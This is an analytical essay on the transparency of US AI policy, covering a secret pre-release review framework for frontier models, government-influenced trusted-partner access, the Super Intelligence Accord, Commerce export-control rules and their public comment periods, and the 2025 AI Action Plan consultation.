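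The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for Congress, warned that under a voluntary scheme major developers might stay out, the criteria might cover too few models, or the review might be too short to find the risks. It also noted that confidential testing was not new, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to major models before and after release. Those agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests either. The June order went further by giving officials a part in choosing who uses a model next.

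### From the May draft to the August text

Trump had planned to sign a stricter version on 21 May, at an Oval Office event with technology executives. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model, according to PPC Land, a marketing-industry news site. Some officials had publicly compared the planned system to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that must approve new drugs before companies can sell them. Tech Policy Press notes that the May draft already ruled out that approach.

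Trump cancelled the event because he disliked the text. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Fortune, 2026). Craig McDonogh, the founder of a consultancy, attributes the delay to pressure from industry figures, including David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser (cited in PPC Land). Trump signed the order without ceremony on 2 June, with the 90-day period reduced to 30 days.

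The shorter period may well be better. A rival may release something stronger within weeks, and a company that found a 90-day wait too long could stay out of a voluntary scheme. On the other hand, the Congressional Research Service's worry about reviews that are too short applies more to 30 days than to 90. The government published no reasoning for either figure, and the public saw the longer one only because Politico obtained the draft and printed it on 22 May. A hospital or a union could have objected to the change in the eleven days that followed, but had no official channel for doing so.

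The agencies then had until 1 August to write the framework itself. The order required them to design it "with AI developers" and mentioned no other participants from outside government. On 3 August Axios reported that they had finished. A White House official told Axios that just because government documents of this kind are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The next day the White House met selected companies to go through the framework.

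Protect Democracy, a nonprofit organisation that is suing to obtain the text, gives these details in its brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026). According to the brief, companies without an invitation knew as little as the public did. Allen (2026) reports in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, the group's summary of its case, that by early September the administration still had not disclosed which companies were involved.

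Without the drafts, outsiders cannot tell how much of the wording came from industry. The companies at the 4 August meetings were probably reading a settled text, because the deadline had passed and officials had already called the work complete. Any real bargaining would have taken place in June and July. For much of June, Anthropic was also negotiating with the government to get its models back online, which probably made it harder for the company to press for changes to the voluntary agreement.

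### What the framework reportedly contains

Sources who had heard about the White House meetings described the framework to Axios, and Protect Democracy's brief collects their account. By their account, a covered frontier model is a closed-source one whose advanced capabilities might endanger national security. Closed-source means that the developer keeps the model on its own servers, as Anthropic does with Claude. During a review of up to 30 days, the model is kept in a high-security environment that logs every access. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review, with no single office in charge.

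If this account is accurate, commenters would have raised several questions during an ordinary comment period. The executive order bases coverage on cyber capabilities that the NSA measures, but a model that is good at biology or at writing propaganda might also endanger national security. The sources said the framework does not clearly define either part of the test. A small developer reading it would therefore not know whether to contact the federal government.

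The framework also leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download, and puts no restrictions on them after release. Nobody can recall a dangerous open model once it is out, so the framework gives officials no early warning about the releases they can do least about afterwards. One argument for the exclusion is that a review ending in a list of trusted partners makes little sense for a model that anyone will soon be able to download. Officials may have had a good reason, perhaps a wish to protect American open models against Chinese competitors, but they have not published it.

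The framework would reportedly limit the access that the developer's own employees have to the model during the review. This may be meant to prevent theft or tampering, but it could also keep the company's safety staff from testing and fixing the model in the weeks before other organisations start using it. If the government had invited public comment, people who do this work would probably have pointed out the problem, and officials could then have written an exception or explained that one already existed.

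### Requests that worked as access rules

The government began choosing early users before it had a framework. On 26 June OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners at the government's request, but officials issued no public order. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened the group's lawsuit, alleges that OpenAI negotiated a private agreement to give the model only to customers the government had vetted. It also states that government agencies designated the partners who regained access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 that same day.

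For a security firm outside the list, the request worked like a regulation, except that a regulation would have stated its conditions and how long they would last. The partners' names and the criteria for choosing them are not public, and the White House has declined to disclose whether any of the partners are foreign governments. A firm left off the list cannot tell whether officials rejected it, overlooked it or never received its name.

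The complaint gives other examples of people this affects. Independent and open-source programmers, who maintain much of the software everyone else runs, seem to have no way to become trusted partners. Businesses don't know whether their competitors have a better tool. A security company's clients cannot find out whether it had early access, even though early access might be a good reason to hire it.

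The administration denies that any of this amounts to approving releases. Its formal position is in section 3(c), which rules out licensing and preclearance, and the vice president has repeated the general point. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that he praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them at a White House event in September. There is no public evidence that an official threatened OpenAI. The company may have agreed that a model with strong hacking skills should go to defenders first, as Anthropic had decided on its own with Mythos.

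But OpenAI received the request while Fable 5 was still offline under the June export-control letter. A company in that position could infer what the consequences of refusing might be without an explicit threat. The Congressional Research Service made a similar connection when it suggested that Congress consider the action against Anthropic together with the order, including its effects on industry compliance. How free OpenAI was to refuse remains uncertain, because no other developer has publicly refused such a request.

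### GOLD EAGLE

The executive order also called for a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House launched on 14 July under the name GOLD EAGLE. AI tools can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, so the clearinghouse is meant to check the reports, rank repairs by urgency and prevent several teams from scanning the same software. The Treasury leads this work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director, the President's adviser on cyber policy. Companies take part voluntarily.

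The White House announced the clearinghouse in a short press release that did not identify the participating companies, the terms of participation or the legal authority for the programme. There is good reason to keep the reports secret until the flaws are repaired, but that reason doesn't apply to the terms of participation. A utility company, for example, might want to know whether it will hear about a flaw in its control systems at the same time as the AI companies.

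Congress also needed some of this information, because its members were voting on liability protection for a programme whose terms the administration had not made public. A 2015 law protects companies from liability when they share data about cyber threats, and it was due to expire on 30 September. A senior official admitted that without the law "this effort is fundamentally challenged". In August the Senate passed a stopgap bill that would extend the protection to 11 December.

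### What 28 organisations asked for

On 9 September a coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology wrote to the President asking him to release the framework. Its 28 signatories included groups that rarely agree on regulation, such as the free-market Americans for Prosperity and the left-leaning Center for American Progress. Consumer, civil-rights and open-government organisations also signed. No labour union signed, but the National Association of Voice Actors, which represents workers directly affected by AI, did.

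In its letter, the coalition concedes that there may be "legitimate reasons to withhold some portions" for confidentiality or national security. It asks for the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. This request is reasonable, except perhaps for the operational details. Disclosing where the government stores a model during review could help a thief, and disclosing which attacks its tests include could let a developer train its model to pass. The coalition could have strengthened its request by separating such details from the ones that outsiders need, such as who decides, by what criteria and within what time.

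The signatories also argued that a framework only the largest companies have read may suit those companies' products and leave smaller and open-source laboratories guessing at its contents. They added that members of Congress were writing AI legislation without seeing the framework their bills might replace or make permanent. Although the signatories wrote that officials should develop the framework transparently, they did not ask for a comment period or a seat for themselves. Their specific request was for information, the lowest step on the scale from information to veto.

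### The suit for the text

Protect Democracy tried to obtain the framework through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request records from a federal agency and sue if the agency does not provide them. On 7 August it sent the same request to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the Treasury, the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It asked for the text of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, along with records identifying the companies in each and the legal authority for each. It did not ask for the classified benchmarks and thresholds.

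The group also asked for expedited processing, which moves an urgent request ahead of others. An agency has ten days to decide whether to grant it. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. BIS and the Treasury did not acknowledge the request in time, according to the brief, and the science office asked Protect Democracy to resend it by another route.

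On 1 September, having received no records, Protect Democracy sued in the federal court in Washington. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an early order that would have required the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by the end of the month. The agencies were not yet very late, as the ordinary deadline for three of them to answer was 4 September. The early dispute was therefore about whether the request should be handled ahead of others.

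The brief's case for urgency is uneven. It relies heavily on the expiry of the 2015 law, but that expiry concerns GOLD EAGLE more than the review framework, and Congress was already preparing to postpone it. Its better argument is that developers release new frontier models every few weeks or months. Each release might involve new decisions about who gets access, and several rounds of those decisions would be over before an ordinary records case ended. Courts have ordered quick disclosure for similar reasons in disputes over records about the census, an impeachment and a warrantless wiretapping programme, though the brief acknowledges that such orders are uncommon.

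FOIA exempts classified information, companies' trade secrets and internal government deliberations, among other things. Drafts of the framework and officials' emails about them might well qualify as deliberations. The finished text is harder to withhold on that ground because it records a decision rather than advice. Companies could object on commercial grounds to the release of a list of participants, since they may not want attackers to know that they have early access to a powerful model. The government could meet that concern by publishing the selection criteria and the number of partners in each industry without naming them.

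Even full disclosure of the framework would give outsiders only part of what notice and comment offers. They could read and criticise it, and some might find grounds for a lawsuit, but the agencies would have no duty to reply to the criticism or reconsider any of the text.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, three weeks after the coalition's letter, the White House published a set of commitments by the companies, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. The accord's name follows an executive order of the same day that directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

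The core of the Accord is a four-point "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) describes it as a plan for independent audits and "robust internal controls". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions oversight by company boards. "Morally binding" was Trump's phrase. The Accord is voluntary, and the September text set no dates.

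A few days later, on 4 October, Trump announced the task force that supervises it, the Super Intelligence Force. Its chair and vice chairs are all government officials. The chair is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and the vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor of the Office of Personnel Management, which runs the federal civil service. Xinhua's *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) reports that the task force will also handle the government's engagement with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure, religious organisations, consumers and public interest groups. This is a wider group than the one that met in August, but it does not include workers or their unions.

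Engaging with a group can mean anything from adding it to a mailing list to negotiating with it regularly. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force also asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to study AI risks. The council, a panel of outside experts, falls under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, so its part of the work may be more open than the rest. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run the working group on the Accord. The first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

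After the task force had met the six companies, the White House gave dates for their commitments on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates from the White House statement. By 31 December, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The commitments set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

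The companies evidently write the standards themselves. The statement calls the standards "internal", lists them among the things each company has promised to put in place, and names no outside body to draft or approve them. An auditor will therefore check each company against that company's own rules, and a company with modest standards could pass more easily than one with demanding ones. The roadmap is the only item on the list that the companies have to announce. They have not promised to publish the standards or the auditors' findings, and they have given labour, civil society and the public no part in writing either.

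This arrangement could still become more open. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees a similar organisation for stockbrokers. That organisation writes its own rules, but it must file proposed changes with the commission, which generally publishes them and invites comments. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief AI officer, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that self-regulation can work for AI if the major stakeholders, including the government, collaborate. If an AI organisation had a similar filing requirement, those stakeholders could include people who neither build models nor work for the state.

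### Whether a voluntary scheme needs public notice

Defenders of the framework can argue that none of this calls for public procedure. Notice and comment exists because regulations bind people who had no say in them, but companies can decline to join the framework, and six companies chose to make the promises in the Accord. Public drafting would also have taken longer than the 60 days in the order, and developers might tell officials less about their weaknesses if they expected every arrangement to become public.

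This is probably a correct reading of section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act. The framework could pass as a general statement of policy, and the NSA's role would also let the government invoke the exemption for military functions. A court might disregard the word "voluntary" if officials treated the framework as compulsory in practice. But a challenger would need evidence of that, and the best evidence would be the framework itself and the letters and calls about it. As Protect Democracy argues in its complaint, courts "cannot review action they cannot identify".

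The argument that participation is voluntary works less well as a reason for not publishing the text at all. A nonbinding policy can still count as a rule under the act's broad definition, and section 552 of title 5, which contains FOIA, separately requires agencies to publish the general policies they adopt. The government could reply that the framework is a set of private arrangements with particular companies, or that one of FOIA's exemptions covers it, but neither reply follows from participation being voluntary.

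The framework is also voluntary only for the companies that sign it. OpenAI could agree to hold back GPT-5.6, but its customers did not agree to the delay, nor did the hospitals and software maintainers that might have used the model to protect themselves. That would matter little in an ordinary private contract, because a business may choose whom it sells to first. Here, officials helped make that choice on behalf of the public, which includes the people who had to wait.

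The Accord is easier to defend on this point because a promise to hire an auditor takes nothing away from a hospital. But the Accord may become less voluntary with time. Stan reported that in October the task force's leaders warned AI companies that late reporting of incidents and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated". Ferguson's agency, the Federal Trade Commission, can sue companies for deceptive claims, which could include broken public promises about safety. If officials start to punish companies for falling short of the January standards, those standards will work like regulation that the companies wrote alone.

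The need for speed and secrecy justifies some of what the government did. The NSA's thresholds and test results should probably stay classified, and 60 days left little time for a full comment period before 1 August. But the agencies could have published the rest of the framework on that date and asked for comments on it while it was in use, so that a rural hospital, for example, would at least have known whom to write to.

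## Federal rules on model weights and chips that were opened to comment

The officials who kept the 2026 framework private could have followed a recent example from the Commerce Department. Between February 2024 and January 2025, the department published three documents about advanced AI and invited public comment on each. In one, it asked whether the government should restrict models whose weights anyone can download. Another would have required developers of very large models to report to the government. The third, the AI Diffusion Rule, restricted exports of advanced chips and, for the first time, of model weights. All three came from the Biden administration, and none of them restricts anyone today.

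### The 2024 questions about open weights

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to study open weights. The NTIA is a Commerce Department agency that advises the President on communications policy. The order required it to consult "the private sector, academia, civil society, and other stakeholders", as quoted by the law firm Cooley (2024). Labour unions could take part as "other stakeholders", though the order did not name them.

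NTIA published its request for comment, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, on 26 February 2024. The order uses "dual-use foundation model" to mean a powerful general-purpose model that could also do serious harm. NTIA asked what should count as "widely available", how the risks of open weights compare with those of closed models, and what kinds of regulation might limit the risks while keeping the benefits. It gave the public 30 days to comment, until 27 March.

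A month is short for questions this broad, and commenters had no draft to criticise. A university could argue that open models help its researchers, but it couldn't object to a threshold that officials hadn't chosen yet. Asking this early does let outsiders supply facts before officials have a text to defend. In *Response to NTIA Request for Comment*, a submission from the think tank CNAS, Withers (2024) looked at how long it takes for a comparable open model to follow a leading closed one, and why rising costs and secrecy might lengthen that gap. The gap matters for any access rule because, if an equally capable open model appears after six months, restricting the closed one gives defenders about six months' head start.

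NTIA received more than 300 comments from researchers, think tanks, civil society and developers such as Meta and OpenAI. In its July 2024 report to the President, NTIA (2024) advised against restricting open weights for the time being because the evidence did not yet justify restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew. The report cites comments throughout, so readers can trace many of its arguments to the people who made them. But NTIA was only giving advice, so this was consultation on the five-step scale.

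President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and no federal restriction on open weights followed. The unpublished 2026 framework excludes open models. This is consistent with the 2024 advice, though the advice may not have influenced the framework.

### The proposed reporting rule

In September 2024 BIS, the bureau that handles export licences, published a draft regulation, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). It would have required quarterly reports that included plans for the next six months. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the requirement would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, and to clusters of computers linked at 300 gigabits per second or faster and capable of at least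 10^20 operations per second.

A cluster that only just met the reporting threshold would need about twelve days, running continuously at full speed, to train a model of the reportable size. Real training runs are less efficient and would take longer. After a company reported, BIS would send it questions. According to FedScoop, these would cover its cybersecurity and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses.

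The proposal did not limit who could use a model, but officials can hardly decide whether a model should be released if they don't know it exists. It would have required what the 2026 framework leaves up to each developer, and a small developer could have read the threshold for itself.

BIS relied mainly on the executive order and the Defense Production Act, as Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters* explains. The act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the President direct industry for national defence. Regulations under it are exempt from the APA's ordinary procedure, but the act normally requires at least 30 days for public comment. BIS allowed the minimum 30 days, from 11 September to 11 October (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024).

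The most consequential objections were to the executive order behind the proposal. Republican critics argued that a law for mobilising industry in an emergency did not authorise routine supervision of AI developers, and the party had promised in its July 2024 platform to repeal the order on the grounds that it would hinder innovation. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, defended the reports as a way to "help us keep pace" with a fast-moving technology. Commenters could suggest a better threshold or a simpler form, but such changes would not have satisfied critics who thought the government lacked the power to ask for the reports.

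When comments closed, BIS had 101 days before the change of president to read them, revise the text and get it through the rest of the government, and it did not finish. The new president then revoked Executive Order 14110, which contained the instruction to write the rule. The Defense Production Act could still have supported a rule, but the new administration did not adopt one, and no developer has to file these reports today. Because BIS never adopted the rule, it did not have to respond to the comments on its thresholds.

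### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS issued its most ambitious AI rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, without first asking for comments. It released the framework on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, as an interim final rule that was legally effective immediately.

For chips, the rule divided the world into three groups. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* counts 18 allies exempt from the restrictions, including Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and about 120 countries subject to caps. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea could not buy the chips at all. The rule also created what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* calls the first export controls on model weights. These covered only certain advanced closed models and did not restrict open weights, as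 NTIA had advised six months earlier. NTIA's report may have had little influence on that choice, because export regulations generally do not cover information that is already public.

The control on weights covered less than the Commerce Department's later letter to Anthropic. Under the control, a developer could have needed a licence to store a model's weights in a Brazilian data centre, but not to let Brazilians use the model remotely.

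The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says it published the rule in the Federal Register on 15 January and gave companies 120 days to comply, or a year for a few provisions. It also held an online public briefing that day. BIS accepted comments for the same 120 days, four times as long as for the open-weights questions or the reporting proposal. Faegre Drinker's *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) shows that comments were due on 15 May, the day companies had to comply. A cloud company that used the whole period to work out how the caps affected it would have sent in its findings on the day the caps began to apply. If it commented sooner, it would still have had to spend money preparing to comply with a rule that BIS might change.

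Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia opposed the rule as soon as it came out. Other American AI companies and several allies argued that it would make the country less competitive and slow innovation, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. Some allies, such as Poland, a member of NATO, objected to being left out of the 18 countries.

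The official record of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) lists only 67 comments by mid-May on a rule that affected most of the world's countries. Many of those with the most to lose probably had better ways to reach a new administration that was already sceptical of its predecessor's AI policy. Nvidia and the Polish government, for example, could get a hearing without filing a comment.

### A rescission by press release

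On 13 May 2025, two days before both deadlines, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. The administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. These reasons resembled the main objections, but they could not have been a considered answer to the comments, because the comment period was still open.

BIS did not propose the rescission or ask for comment on it. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* explains that the regulations had not changed and that BIS had only told its enforcement officials not to apply the new parts. BIS promised to publish a formal notice and a replacement later. Supporters of the caps had two days left to comment on a rule that BIS had already decided to rescind.

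The APA exemption for export controls also covers repeals, so BIS could rescind the rule without taking public comment, just as it had been free to issue it without comment. The only formal public sign of the plan was in the government's agenda of upcoming regulations, where the rule's entry now began with "Rescinding".

The repeal itself took another 18 months. During that time, the regulations still contained licence requirements that officials had promised not to enforce, and companies had to decide how far to trust that promise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a lasting "lack of clarity", especially about passages that had written older BIS guidance into law. When the Commerce Secretary restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026, he used a private letter rather than the published control on closed model weights, which was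 still in the regulations but would not have stopped people abroad from using the models.

BIS handled a different interim rule more openly. In September 2025 it extended export restrictions to the affiliates of listed foreign companies, and in November it published a regulation suspending that rule for a year. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027. BIS did not take comments before either step, but anyone could read that the restrictions were suspended and when the suspension would end. BIS could have published a similar suspension of the Diffusion Rule within days of the press release.

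### The replacement of November 2026

BIS formally repealed most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule, removing the country caps and the control on model weights. Gayed (2026) notes in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that BIS also deleted the definition of "model weights" from the regulations. No published export rule now specifically covers frontier model weights, although Commerce can still address them in a private letter.

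The new rule is mainly about renting chips. Chinese companies that cannot import the best chips can still use them over the internet in data centres abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, roughly the capacity of 760 Nvidia H100 chips. BIS also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes companies headquartered in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of smuggling through these five countries.

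The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule also considerably narrows, but does not wholly reverse, BIS's old position that remote computing is not an export. The rule does this by regulating chip sales according to who will later use the chips.

BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies write about how the threshold works, because BIS adds together the capacity of "linked data centers" that share work over a network. A company with three modest sites might therefore exceed the limit even if no single site does. A Singaporean cloud company could also object to the advantage for its American competitors and explain how it checks its customers.

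It is less clear who will consider the answers. BIS stated in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the President's forum for security policy. Commenters are therefore writing to a bureau that, by its own account, did not write the rule. A good argument will change the rule only if BIS passes the argument on and the Treasury and the Council are willing to revise the text.

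### Comments before and after a rule takes effect

| Proceeding | Comments open | Legal effect | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weights request | 26 February to 27 March 2024 | None | Report published, no restriction followed |
| Reporting proposal | 11 September to 11 October 2024 | None | Never adopted |
| AI Diffusion Rule | 15 January to 15 May 2025 | From 13 January 2025, with most compliance due on 15 May | Mostly repealed on 19 November 2026 |
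| Remote-access rule | 19 November 2026 to 19 January 2027 | From 19 November 2026 | In force, comments still open |

The Commerce Department allowed 30 days for comment on open weights, when it had no policy, and 120 days on the Diffusion Rule, which was already law. People therefore had less time when their comments could have changed more. This has some logic, because a long comment period delays a proposal but not a rule already in force. But a small organisation without a legal department needs the extra weeks most when the text is still open to change.

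Comments made before a decision can remove a provision before it affects anyone. If BIS had first proposed the caps, Poland could have asked to be exempted along with other allies before its companies reconsidered their chip orders. Once a rule is in effect, officials have to admit a mistake to make the same change, and some companies will already have adapted to the rule and may prefer to keep it. For example, an American cloud company that gains customers from a foreign rival because of the November rule has a reason to defend the rival's exclusion, even though it might never have asked for it.

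One advantage of late comments is that they can draw on experience. By January 2027, exporters will know how long a licence takes and whether they can identify a data centre's customers. BIS will then have a little time to use what they report, because data centres that already serve the affected companies have until 17 February to obtain licences. The Diffusion Rule left no such gap between its comment deadline and its compliance date, but it gave companies four months before most of its requirements applied, while most of the November rule applied immediately.

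Other agencies' proposals in the same day's Federal Register followed the ordinary practice of taking comments before a rule takes effect. Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026) lists one from the Securities and Exchange Commission on how companies disclose executives' pay, with comments due on 19 January 2027, the same deadline as for the chip rule. Companies can keep disclosing pay under the old rules while the commission reads the comments, whereas chip exporters are already bound by a rule that nobody outside government had a formal chance to criticise beforehand.

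When officials abandon a rule, the timing of the comments matters less. The reporting proposal never bound anyone and the Diffusion Rule barely did, yet neither group of commenters got a final rule with answers to their objections. The lack of answers hardly mattered to the Diffusion Rule's opponents, because they got what they wanted. The rule's supporters lost without getting the written reasons that a proper repeal would normally have required. The comments stay on the public record, where officials can use them when writing a later rule.

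### Are export controls too sensitive for public comment?

Officials have a serious reason to avoid giving early notice of some export controls. If BIS proposed to require licences for chips going to Malaysia and took comments for 60 days, buyers there could use that time to stockpile chips that would keep working for years after the rule took effect. Model weights are even harder to control, because someone can copy them abroad in hours and nobody can get them back. Commerce relied on the exemption in the Export Control Reform Act to issue the November rule without prior comment.

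But BIS can still choose to take comments under the exemption. Its own standard wording is that changes "can be imposed" without prior notice and comment. Whether secrecy helps depends on the case, and for the Diffusion Rule it probably achieved little. Everyone could read the caps on 15 January and most of the requirements did not apply until 15 May, so a buyer who wanted to stockpile had four months to try. BIS could have published the same text as a proposal in January, taken comments for 60 days and adopted a corrected version in time for the same date in May. It more likely hurried because of the inauguration on 20 January, since a new administration can drop a proposal more easily than a rule, though the new administration later dropped the rule too.

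The November rule was not kept very secret either. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* described its purpose before BIS issued it, and Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* reported that officials might share the draft with industry as early as September. If they did, the companies best able to rush their shipments learned of the rule first. Chinese customers could also read the news reports. People without contacts in Washington remained uninformed, though they could have done the least to undermine the rule.

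A rule can be less sensitive than the facts behind it, and part of the confusion comes from treating the two alike. Under the reporting proposal, anyone could read the 10^26 threshold and argue that it was too high, while the answers that companies later gave about their security could stay confidential. Export officials can often do the same by publishing the threshold for a data centre and withholding the intelligence about which data centres serve the Chinese military.

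Secrecy is much easier to defend when officials are about to name a particular buyer, or have just discovered that someone is moving weights out of the country, because the control then works only if it comes as a surprise. Secrecy could preserve little surprise for a worldwide system of caps that took effect in stages.

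## National AI strategy consultations in the United States and Canada

Governments have less reason to keep a national AI strategy secret than an export control, because announcing the strategy's priorities early doesn't make it easier to smuggle chips. In 2025 the United States and Canada each asked the public what such a strategy should contain, and each heard from more than 10,000 people and organisations. Neither government was legally required to respond to them, whereas a US agency must respond to significant comments on a proposed rule.

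### The request for an AI Action Plan

On 23 January 2025 President Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for ideas through the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), which appeared in the Federal Register on 6 February. Anyone could send up to 15 pages by 15 March, 37 days later. The White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan* (2025) gives the period as seven weeks, which is right only counting from the President's order.

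The notice listed about twenty topics, from chips and energy to education and export controls, and welcomed others, but it included no draft plan. The plan already had a fixed purpose, which was to strengthen American dominance in AI and keep burdensome requirements from holding companies back. A nurse could write in to say that hospitals were adopting AI too quickly, but officials had asked how the country could lead. The notice promised only that officials would consider the comments.

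OSTP published the comments on 24 April, three months before the plan came out, so outside researchers could study them while officials were still writing it.

### What individuals, companies and unions wrote

The Trump administration's consultation on AI received 10,068 submissions, 9,313 of them from individuals. IFP, a Washington think tank, used AI to sort them for *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). About 95 per cent of the individuals wrote about copyright, many of them about how training models on artists' work affects the artists. IFP judged over 90 per cent of the individual submissions to be extremely short, negative and without substance, and it focused mainly on the 721 submissions from organisations. Developers of frontier models tended to write about infrastructure and deregulation, and to avoid ethics, civil rights and evidence of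 risks.

Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to analyze the full set. The companies had different priorities. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon put speed first, while IBM and Microsoft wanted voluntary standards that would help customers trust AI. Anthropic asked the government to require developers to test their models for national-security risks if evidence of such risks emerged. Most of the industry agreed that federal law should override state AI laws, but civil-society groups tended to welcome experiments by the states.

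It is much harder to learn from these analyses what unions wanted. Carvão and colleagues gave their model labels such as "Startup", "Academia" and "Trade Group", but none for unions, and their 45 close readings did not include a union. Their "Civil Society" category includes individuals, charities, JPMorgan and PepsiCo, so readers can learn little about organised labour from the paper's findings on civil society.

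Four labour bodies, including the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Musicians, signed a joint submission with the record companies' association, the RIAA (RIAA, 2025). The signatories asked for a plan that would require developers to license copyrighted works before training on them and give creators a voice in policy. The unions agreed on copyright with the companies that employ or pay their members, but a union with a complaint about those companies would have had to submit it separately.

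### What the plan adopted

The White House published the plan on 23 July 2025. *AI in every home*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, compared it with the 755 submissions that did not come from individuals. The table compares some prominent requests with the plan's contents, drawing on IAPP, Carvão and colleagues, and the copy of the plan in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).

| Request | Who made it | What the plan did |
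|---|---|---|
| Override state AI laws | OpenAI, Meta, Google | Told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal money |
| Support open models | Meta, IBM | Endorsed them and left release decisions to developers |
| Speed up permits for data centres and power | Amazon, Anthropic | Adopted, with a separate executive order |
| Require security tests of powerful models | Anthropic | Supported research and government evaluations, without a requirement |
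| License copyrighted training material | Unions, record companies, many individuals | Did not mention copyright |
| Require bias audits | Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Told officials to remove references to diversity from a federal guide to AI risk |

Companies got more of what they asked for than individuals did, but a match between a request and the plan is weak evidence that the request influenced it. The administration had backed a freeze on state AI laws in Congress before it wrote the plan, and would probably have targeted those laws even if Meta had not commented. Anthropic's *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan* states that many of the plan's recommendations reflect the company's submission, which may mean only that the company and the administration agreed. IAPP found that few organisations had made "woke AI" a priority, but the plan did, and the President signed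 an executive order on it the day the plan was released.

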